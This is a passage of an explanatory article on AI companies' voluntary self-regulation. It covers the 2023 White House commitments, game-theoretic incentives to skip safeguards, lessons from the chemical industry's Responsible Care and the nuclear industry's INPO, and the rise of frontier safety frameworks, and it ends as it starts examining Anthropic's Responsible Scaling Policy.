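# Voluntary self-regulation of AI companies and its adoption as government policy

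## What voluntary self-regulation means

Voluntary self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce rules for their own conduct without being legally required to. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of the rules on how to test, secure and release the most capable models began as promises by the companies that build them. Several governments, especially that of the United States, have since made such promises a main part of their AI policy.

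In July 2023, for example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would red-team new models before releasing them to the public. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The promise is the first of eight in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It covers tests by a company's own staff and by outside experts for risks including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

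How firmly a promise like this binds a company depends on who wrote it, who checks it and what happens if the company breaks it. The companies and the White House wrote this one together. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reported for CNN that they had negotiated the text since May, and that the White House also consulted safety and ethics experts outside the industry. The companies promised to publish their test results, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the commitments included no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

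White House officials acknowledged at the time that they had no means of enforcement if a company broke its commitments. A company that skipped the tests would have risked bad publicity and displeasing an administration that was preparing legislation. It might also have faced action under general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has signalled that it can act against deceptive claims about AI and inadequate safeguards without an AI-specific statute, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026).

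### Self-regulation and its alternatives

Other ways of governing a company give different answers to the same three questions.

| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies, alone or as an industry | The companies themselves | Damage to reputation, pressure from peers |
| Co-regulation | Law sets the goal or duty, companies write the detail | Companies, with a public authority behind them | The authority can step in or seek a penalty |
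| Regulation by a public agency | Legislature or agency | The agency | Fines, orders, refusal of approval |
| Market-oriented governance | Buyers, investors and insurers, through their terms | Private auditors and the buyers, investors and insurers themselves | Lost sales, dearer capital, no insurance |

Co-regulation differs from self-regulation in having a legal backstop, meaning a credible prospect of binding rules or penalties if the companies' own rules fail. *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement by the British communications regulator Ofcom, draws the same distinction. The backstop matters most when profit conflicts with the public interest. Ofcom argued in a note reprinted in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013) that co-regulation handles such conflicts better than self-regulation, because the companies must resolve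 them or face a sanction.

The typical AI example of self-regulation is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes the framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the framework when it likes. California turned this arrangement into co-regulation in 2025 by enacting Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek fines if they don't, but each developer still decides most of what its framework contains.

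*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories with regulation by a public agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees AI medical devices. It uses six criteria, including whether people affected by a decision have any power to contest it. The paper rates the FDA's oversight strong or adequate on five of the six, and the voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two. These ratings are researchers' judgements about institutional design and do not measure which arrangement prevents more harm.

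In market-oriented governance, pressure on AI companies comes from parties with money at stake. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four channels for it: insurance, auditing, procurement and investor due diligence. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not think markets alone can protect the public. Advocates of "regulatory markets" would add state authority by having governments license private regulators that compete with one another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out one version.

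### Four forms of voluntary rule

People use "voluntary commitments" loosely for at least four different things. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, cites an example of each as a reference case for industry self-regulation: individual companies' scaling policies (an early name for frontier safety frameworks), the Frontier Model Forum, the 2023 White House commitments, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

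A single company's policy is the easiest to change, since nobody else has to agree. Such policies include safety frameworks and the lists of ethical principles that Google, Microsoft and others adopted before the term "frontier model" came into use.

An industry code needs agreement among competitors, and a company that dislikes the code can stay out. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work out shared safety practices. The Partnership on AI, an older coalition, has a wider membership and remit. Wong writes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that the largest companies tend to lead self-regulation because they can best afford the research and advocacy, so the resulting rules may suit them better than they suit smaller rivals.

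A government can hold a company to a promise the company has made to it, at least by threatening a law. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in separating negotiated agreements of this kind from open challenges, which any company may take up, and from programmes that industry runs without the state. Governments expect companies that sign negotiated agreements to comply, and often threaten regulation if they don't. The 2023 commitments fit this description, because the companies intended them to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a bridge to that regulation. The force of such a promise therefore depends a good deal on the government that receives it. In September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed an accord that he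 described as "morally binding", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Letting the government inspect a model is different from self-regulation. Under a 2026 executive order, some developers may give federal agencies access to a model for security tests shortly before its release. BBB National Programs argues that such reviews help developers and the government understand the risks but do not amount to accountability, which usually requires standards and independent evaluation. The organization runs self-regulation schemes, so it has a stake in this distinction.

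A company may adopt all, some or none of a technical standard such as NIST's framework, a general guide to finding, assessing and managing AI risks. Such a standard can still gain force over time, because courts and regulators look to recognised standards when they decide what counts as reasonable conduct. The four forms also overlap. In the second of their 2023 promises, the companies promised to join a forum for shared safety standards, and the text lists NIST's framework as an example.

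### Developers, system cards and auditors

Most of these rules concern a small group of companies called frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues treat an AI system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. This excludes businesses that only build products on someone else's model, and a developer that didn't improve its systems for a year would lose the status.

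In July 2023, the voluntary commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without having to test it under the commitments. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each signatory's own most advanced model, so a trailing company's new flagship model was also covered.

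Outsiders learn about a new model mainly from its system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The developer decides what the card includes. Brundage and colleagues complain that such public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

An external auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company does what its rules say. The outside experts in the 2023 promise instead probe a model for weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI auditor as one who uses non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to measure its practices against a standard. The value of an audit depends heavily on that standard. Harrison describes the Canadian Responsible Care programme, an industry code under which auditors checked that each facility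 had all the parts of an environmental management system in place but did not check its environmental performance. Similarly, an AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had a testing procedure would not have checked how safe its models were.

### Why AI began with self-regulation

AI companies knew most of what a regulator would have needed to know. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, observes that private firms do most AI research and development, can pay for the scarcest talent and have details about data and model design that outsiders lack. Officials acknowledged this in 2023. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, told CNN that the commitments would help both government and industry develop the capacity to make AI safe.

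Companies also had the advantage of speed, since they can rewrite their own policies in weeks. Scholars of technology policy speak of a "pacing problem" when a technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. The European Union had been working on its AI Act for some years when generative AI became popular in late 2022. According to Schiff, this largely blindsided the people involved, who then had to adapt the draft in a hurry. But Wong notes that part of the delay in law-making comes from procedures that make legislators hear a range of views and answer to voters, and a company that writes its own rules skips these procedures.

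Agreement was easy because few AI companies were involved. The Biden administration could meet all the chief executives it needed at once, and only 16 companies ever signed the 2023 commitments. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme for cutting toxic pollution, had to appeal to every firm that released any of 17 substances.

The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them help write the rules, but a much weaker reason to let them check their own compliance, since companies in other industries routinely open confidential records to financial auditors and their computer systems to hired security testers. Schiff also points out that AI firms have their own reasons to lead on governance, including the chance to secure favourable rules and an advantage over later entrants.

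### Compliance and constraint

A commitment constrains a developer if, because of it, the developer acts differently than it otherwise would have and gives something up by doing so. A developer complies with a commitment if it does what it promised, whatever it had planned to do. Suppose a developer would have spent two weeks on outside testing anyway. If it promises two weeks and spends two, it complies fully, but the promise hasn't constrained it. If it instead promises six weeks and spends four because of the promise, it has been constrained even though it didn't comply.

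The definition should include what a company gives up, because changes that require no sacrifice don't show how it will behave when a rival is about to overtake it. A promise can also constrain a developer without improving safety, for example by requiring expensive tests that find nothing useful.

The distinction comes from an older argument about treaties. In the 1990s a group of scholars observed that states mostly keep their international agreements with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They compared the mistake to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at orchestra concerts, finds no more in the district that cut rehearsals, and decides that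 rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras that practiced less may have picked easier music.

Downs and colleagues therefore proposed to judge a treaty by its depth, the distance between what it requires and what the states would have done without it. In their model of how depth relates to enforcement, two states that each charge tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them and punish cheating by returning to high tariffs. A threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperation. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, and AI developers are not states. But developers choose their promises at least as freely as states choose treaties, so a good record of compliance is just as hard to interpret.

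The seven companies promised both internal and external red-teaming. According to Diamond, most of them already ran internal red-teaming in July 2023, so for them that half of the promise described existing practice. The new part was that all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. If the promise constrained any of the companies, the effect is most likely to appear in outside testing.

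Measuring the effect of a voluntary programme requires an estimate of what the companies would have done without it, a baseline known as business as usual. Harrison, writing about environmental programmes, warns against simply comparing a company's conduct with its conduct in an earlier year. Companies might have improved anyway, and those that sign up are often already inclined to act. Governments that choose voluntary promises instead of a statute must also estimate what the statute would have achieved, which is harder still.

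The data for any of this are often missing. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, 118 of which did not require companies to report their monitoring results. Wang and colleagues recommend that future AI commitments require each company to report publicly, for instance after six months, on what it did and whether it would have done the same without the commitment. Outsiders would have to read the second part with care, since a company that hopes to avert a law has an incentive to exaggerate the commitment's effect.

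## Why companies regulate themselves, and when it has worked in other industries

Companies usually have several reasons to regulate themselves, which affect how much they do and how long they keep it up. A company that only wants to avert a law can drop its promise once the threat of the law has passed, while one that fears an explosion at its own plant has reason to be careful for as long as the plant runs.

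### Motives

Forestalling means self-regulating to weaken the demand for binding law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model it as a contest between an industry and consumers who want stricter rules. The companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which is costly. If the companies have done enough, a law would add too little to justify that cost.

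Suppose a law would bring consumers benefits worth 10, and a successful campaign for it would cost them 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody campaigns for it. Consumers do at least as well as if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid the law's remaining requirements. But if a campaign would cost 9, protection worth slightly more than 1 is enough to prevent it. The companies' offer therefore depends as much on how easily the public can organise as on how much harm it suffers.

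Maxwell and colleagues point out that companies forestall regulation by making their opponents better off, whereas a company normally keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less rewarding. They tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases as membership grew. Members of these groups can also press companies as neighbours and customers, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole effect.

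Self-regulation that forestalls laws can leave the public with very little protection. The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill recounts how US electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and turned to a voluntary action plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash gave way in Tennessee, spilling more than a billion gallons. Determining whether AI companies' promises have delayed laws in a similar way would take evidence beyond the model.

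Companies also regulate themselves because those in the same industry often share a reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. A few disasters caused much of the decline, above all the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant told chemical companies apart, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation on its own. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

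Companies that share a reputation don't always act more safely, because their industry association can also protect that reputation with better publicity. King and Lenox compare the chemical industry with a community of fishermen, who lose their catch if they overfish. Pollution, however, hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation with the public.

Membership of a programme can also signal quality. Customers and investors can't easily inspect a company's safety work, so a careful company may join a demanding programme to show that it is careful. This only works if careless companies find it harder to join. If an association admits anyone who signs, careless companies may have the most to gain, because membership helps protect them from blame if something goes wrong. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*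 (Lenox, 2004) discusses it alongside moral hazard, in which members shirk where nobody can see, and free riding, in which some companies benefit from a better reputation that others have earned.

Some companies want stricter rules because the rules would hurt their rivals more. In their study of the EPA's 33/50 programme, Innes and Sam (2008) list this as one motive for voluntarily cutting pollution, along with fewer inspections, less exposure to future liability and protection from boycotts. An AI developer that already employs a large testing team would lose little if testing became compulsory, while a smaller competitor might have to delay its next model. A company with this motive hopes its own practice will become law, unlike one that regulates itself to forestall legislation. Because a company may support regulation for this reason, its support is weak evidence of concern for the public.

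Sincere concern exists, but outsiders find it hard to identify. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, wrote that the sudden spread of voluntary environmental protection seemed "strange, if not downright suspicious". One innocent explanation Lyon considers is that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so cleaning up also cuts costs. Managers who act for that reason may be sincere, but nobody can tell from this whether they would still clean up at a loss. How long sincere managers can keep accepting a loss depends partly on their competitors.

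### Two developers in one market

A hypothetical example shows why self-regulation is difficult. Two AI developers each have sales of 10 in a market worth 20. Safeguards cost each developer 2. A developer that skips them has an expected loss of 4 from accidents, but it releases its models sooner and takes 5 in sales from a rival that keeps its safeguards.

If both keep their safeguards, each earns 10 − 2 = 8. If both skip them, neither gains sales from the other and each earns 10 − 4 = 6. If only one skips them, it earns 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 and its rival earns 10 − 5 − 2 = 3.

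| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps safeguards | 8 (rival earns 8) | 3 (rival earns 11) |
| Developer skips safeguards | 11 (rival earns 3) | 6 (rival earns 6) |

A developer earns more by skipping its safeguards whatever its rival does: 11 instead of 8 if the rival keeps its safeguards, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival skips them. Game theorists call skipping a dominant strategy. Yet each developer earns 2 less when both skip than when both keep their safeguards. Both therefore have good reason to sign an agreement to keep them, but each could still earn more by breaking it.

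Skipping raises a developer's profit by 3 in either case, so an expected penalty above 3 makes skipping less profitable than not skipping. With an expected penalty of 4, a developer earns 7 by skipping and 8 by not skipping in one case, and 2 and 3 in the other. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If an inspector catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 30, which is more than the entire market is worth. If the inspector catches half of them, a fine above 6 is enough. Better inspection can therefore deter skipping without fines too large for a legislature to impose or a company to pay.

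A shared reputation doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose an accident at one developer frightens the public about both, so that skipping also imposes an expected loss of 4 on the rival. If both skip, each now earns only 2. But each still gains 3 by skipping, because the added loss falls on the other. The shared reputation therefore gives them a stronger reason to want joint enforcement, but without enforcement their incentive to skip is unchanged.

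A developer that sincerely cares about others, enough to give up more than 3 to avoid harming them, keeps its safeguards whatever its rival does. But if the rival doesn't share that concern, it earns 11 to the developer's 3 and has much more to spend on its next model.

The example leaves out repeated play. Suppose the two developers compete every year, and each keeps its safeguards until the other skips them, then skips its own in every later year. A developer that skips first gains 3 once and loses 2 in each later year. If it values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which exceeds 3 when *d* is above 0.6. A patient developer therefore keeps its safeguards without any regulator. This works only if each developer can see what the other does. It also fails if a developer expects one early release to give it a lead that nobody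 can close, because later years then hardly matter.

The example also leaves out customers who would pay for safety. If enough of them stayed with the careful developer that its rival gained less than 2 in sales instead of 5, the rival would lose money by skipping safeguards. Customers would need reliable information about safeguards to make that choice. The example also counts harm to the public only where it costs a developer money, so the true damage may be far greater than 4.

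### The general case for and against

Supporters of self-regulation value its speed. The US nuclear power industry set up its own safety inspectorate in December 1979, two months after a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told it to police itself. But industries sometimes cause the government delays that make self-regulation look fast by comparison. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, favoured voluntary practices and spent years resisting a federal rule requiring offshore operators to have complete safety management systems. According to the oil spill commission, the US government announced the rule only in September 2010, after the Gulf blowout and almost two decades after Britain adopted the approach.

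Companies' greater expertise is another argument for self-regulation, but a government can use their experts and keep authority over the decision. The Federal Aviation Administration relies on engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing to approve some technical data on its behalf. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill praised this arrangement in 2011. Congressional investigators were much more critical after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, so a government that relies on company experts also needs to supervise them.

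Self-regulation also gives companies flexibility. A company that knows its own plant can often find a cheaper way to reach a goal than the one a regulator would prescribe. But a flexible rule may require almost nothing. The chemical industry's code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A rule can avoid this problem by setting the result companies must reach and letting them choose their methods.

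Opponents of self-regulation argue that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges itself. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later, after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. Defenders reply that companies suffer from each other's failures and so have a reason to police each other. That argument has some merit where companies can inspect and punish their peers, but the banks in this programme were assessing themselves.

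The other main objection is that the public has no say. People who live beside a chemical plant don't vote in its trade association. A defender can answer that legislators can still overrule any private code, and that the public benefits from this threat even without acting on it, as in the forestalling model. But the threat protects people who could organise a serious campaign more than it protects those who don't know they are at risk or are too scattered to organise.

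### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is an unusually good test of these arguments because many chemical companies joined it, many did not, and all large plants had to report their emissions. The programme began in Canada in 1985. Members of the US industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified their own version in October 1989, and the association made participation a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

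Members accepted ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency response. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

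King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' reported emissions, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Without this adjustment, a large pesticide factory would look careless beside a small maker of industrial gases.

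Larger firms, firms concentrated in chemicals and firms with well-known names had more at stake in the industry's reputation, and they joined more often. Firms that polluted more than their peers also joined more often, which is consistent with adverse selection. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members on the relative measure, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, and were cautious about calling it harmful.

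The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the same years. Members of Responsible Care cut their emissions no faster after the programme began than before it, while the rest of the industry began cutting faster. Someone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the programme with the decline. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members, which would be a benefit its founders had not planned.

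Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't show. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the pollution of the plant in question. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on its plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana, so the Louisiana plant offers a fairer test of how membership affects emissions.

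By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to a comparable plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of normal progress. The method would fail if, for example, lessons learned in New Jersey also reduced emissions in Louisiana, but that would tend to make the programme look better than it was. It is less clear why membership would increase pollution. King and Lenox had suggested that a company might join to escape outside pressure and then relax its efforts, and the result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

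The programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

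An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. In the two-developer example, a company with more to lose from its own accidents has less to gain by skipping safeguards. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) likewise suggests that companies may follow safety rules out of self-interest, but it found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. The early benefit may have faded, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

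Critics had said the programme lacked certification by independent auditors. The association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, made this compulsory from 2005 and required every member to complete a first audit by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after this change and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. These results don't rule out a small improvement, but outside certification clearly didn't make the programme much more effective.

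This may be because of what the auditors checked. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the auditors, like those in the Canadian programme, certified management systems rather than emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that who chooses and pays an auditor can also matter.

The same draft partly supports the argument from speed. Government rules covered only 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, so for some years the industry's code went well beyond the law. The association added checks much later than the code, introducing voluntary peer review in 1996 and compulsory audits in 2005.

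### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry built a programme with much more intrusive checks. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down, and in response the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO's transformation of nuclear safety as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since an accident at a badly run plant could ruin even the companies that ran theirs well.

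The oil spill commission described INPO's methods in 2011, when 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that inspection only and had to come from companies other than the one being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two weeks on review. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined measures such as safety system performance and workers' radiation exposure.

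INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. One chief executive said the meeting focused "the whole top level of the utility industry" on the poor performer.

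These grades also affected companies' insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged highly rated plants lower premiums. The insurer required a company either to belong to INPO or to show equivalent oversight, though no company had ever tried the second option. In practice, if a company had left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed removing its coverage.

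INPO had the backing of the insurer and also of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. From December 1984, for example, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't satisfy the inspectors, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had no legal power to close the plant or dismiss anyone, but the company had to take its criticism seriously because the NRC could keep the plant closed.

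The NRC also continued to inspect plants itself. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had also decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

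INPO's reports are confidential, so in those cases the public may not have learned of the problem. INPO officials told GAO that publishing them would make companies less candid and more likely to do only what the law required. GAO still recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. Confidentiality may well help inspectors learn more, but the public must then rely on the regulator to act on what they find.

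The industry's safety record improved greatly. The oil spill commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of collective radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because all the operating companies belonged, leaving researchers no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. This makes the evidence that INPO worked weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also said that INPO's inspections at some plants were not rigorous enough, and has questioned whether a body that depends on industry funding can be impartial.

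### What separated the two, and what holds for AI

The accidents at Bhopal and Three Mile Island each frightened an entire industry into action, but chemical companies adopted a code without real penalties, while nuclear companies accepted inspection by their peers. A shared reputation doesn't explain this difference, because both industries had one. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a research summary from the Tuck School of Business, lists three conditions that help self-regulation work: an outside threat that can discipline members, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had the forum from the start but no independent audits for its first 15 years.

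Competition was also weaker in nuclear power because, as King and Lenox point out, drawing on Rees, government regulation limited economic rivalry between the utilities. In the two-developer example, weaker competition would remove the 5 in sales that a careless company takes from a careful one. Skipping safeguards would then save 2 and cost 4, so even a selfish company would keep them. INPO may have succeeded partly because its members had less to gain from cheating. Frontier AI developers compete for many of the same customers, and one that delays a model for further tests can lose business to a rival that does not.

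Weak competition also made peer inspection easier. A utility could let another company's engineers examine its plant without giving secrets to a direct rival. The oil spill commission warned that if the oil industry copied INPO, inspectors would see technology that companies wanted to keep from each other. AI developers have similar reasons to keep a rival's employees away from unreleased models and training methods. They could hire independent auditors under confidentiality agreements instead, but would lose some of the peer pressure that made INPO effective. Antitrust law also often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other.

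AI resembles nuclear power in having few leading companies. Sixteen companies signed the 2023 White House commitments, compared with 26 nuclear operators, and some of the signatories can already discuss and revise shared practices through the Frontier Model Forum. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) covered its whole industry. A company couldn't run a reactor without a licence, and leaving INPO would have endangered its insurance. An AI developer can stay outside any voluntary agreement and still release its models.

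Legal enforcement is also weaker for AI than for nuclear power. US developers don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model, and California's attorney general can seek fines but has no equivalent of the NRC's permanent inspectors at each site. Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure, as they did in nuclear power, but only if they are willing to cover AI-related harms.

Measurement may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. Nuclear inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and compare radiation exposure across a small number of reactor designs. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no agreed measure comparable to pounds of toxic emissions. Their systems also change with each new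 model, so a test that was informative last year may be of little use for evaluating the next release.

The contrast between accidents and pollution at chemical plants suggests that voluntary rules will work better for some AI risks than for others. A developer loses a valuable asset if thieves steal its model, so it has good reason to guard against theft without being told. If the model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the damage would fall on other people.

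## How AI developers write their own safety rules

AI companies began writing rules for themselves years before their models could help anyone build a weapon. The early rules were lists of values so general that a company could hardly violate them. Since 2023, the leading developers have added more specific rules, called frontier safety frameworks.

### Principles without tests

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. Members endorsed tenets that included a promise to try to make AI benefit as many people as possible. The Partnership later admitted charities and universities. It publishes research and recommended practices but doesn't inspect its members. Microsoft adopted six principles in 2018, including fairness, transparency and accountability. Google published seven objectives that year, the first being that AI should be socially beneficial.

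Companies can do almost anything and still comply with principles like these. For example, a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay could be called fair if it makes each kind of mistake equally often for men and women, or if a given score means the same chance of repayment for both. If men and women repay at different rates, the model usually can't meet both definitions. A company committed to "fairness" can choose whichever definition its product meets. The principles also contained no deadlines and no tests that a product could fail.

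Two promises from 2018 were more specific. Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and an outsider could in principle have caught the company building one of them. Google deleted the list in February 2025. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would have judged both the rival's values and its chances.

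### From principles to thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

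It is easier for a company to promise strict safeguards if its AI becomes dangerous than to adopt them immediately. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and the company pays for the safeguards only once it needs them. But by then the company has a finished model to sell, so it has the most reason to reconsider its promise just when it has to pay for the safeguards.

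OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". Google DeepMind (2024) published its own framework the following May, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Other developers published theirs after governments asked for such documents at the Seoul summit that month. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver.

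### One threshold from start to finish

The easiest way to understand the parts of a framework is to follow a single danger through one framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

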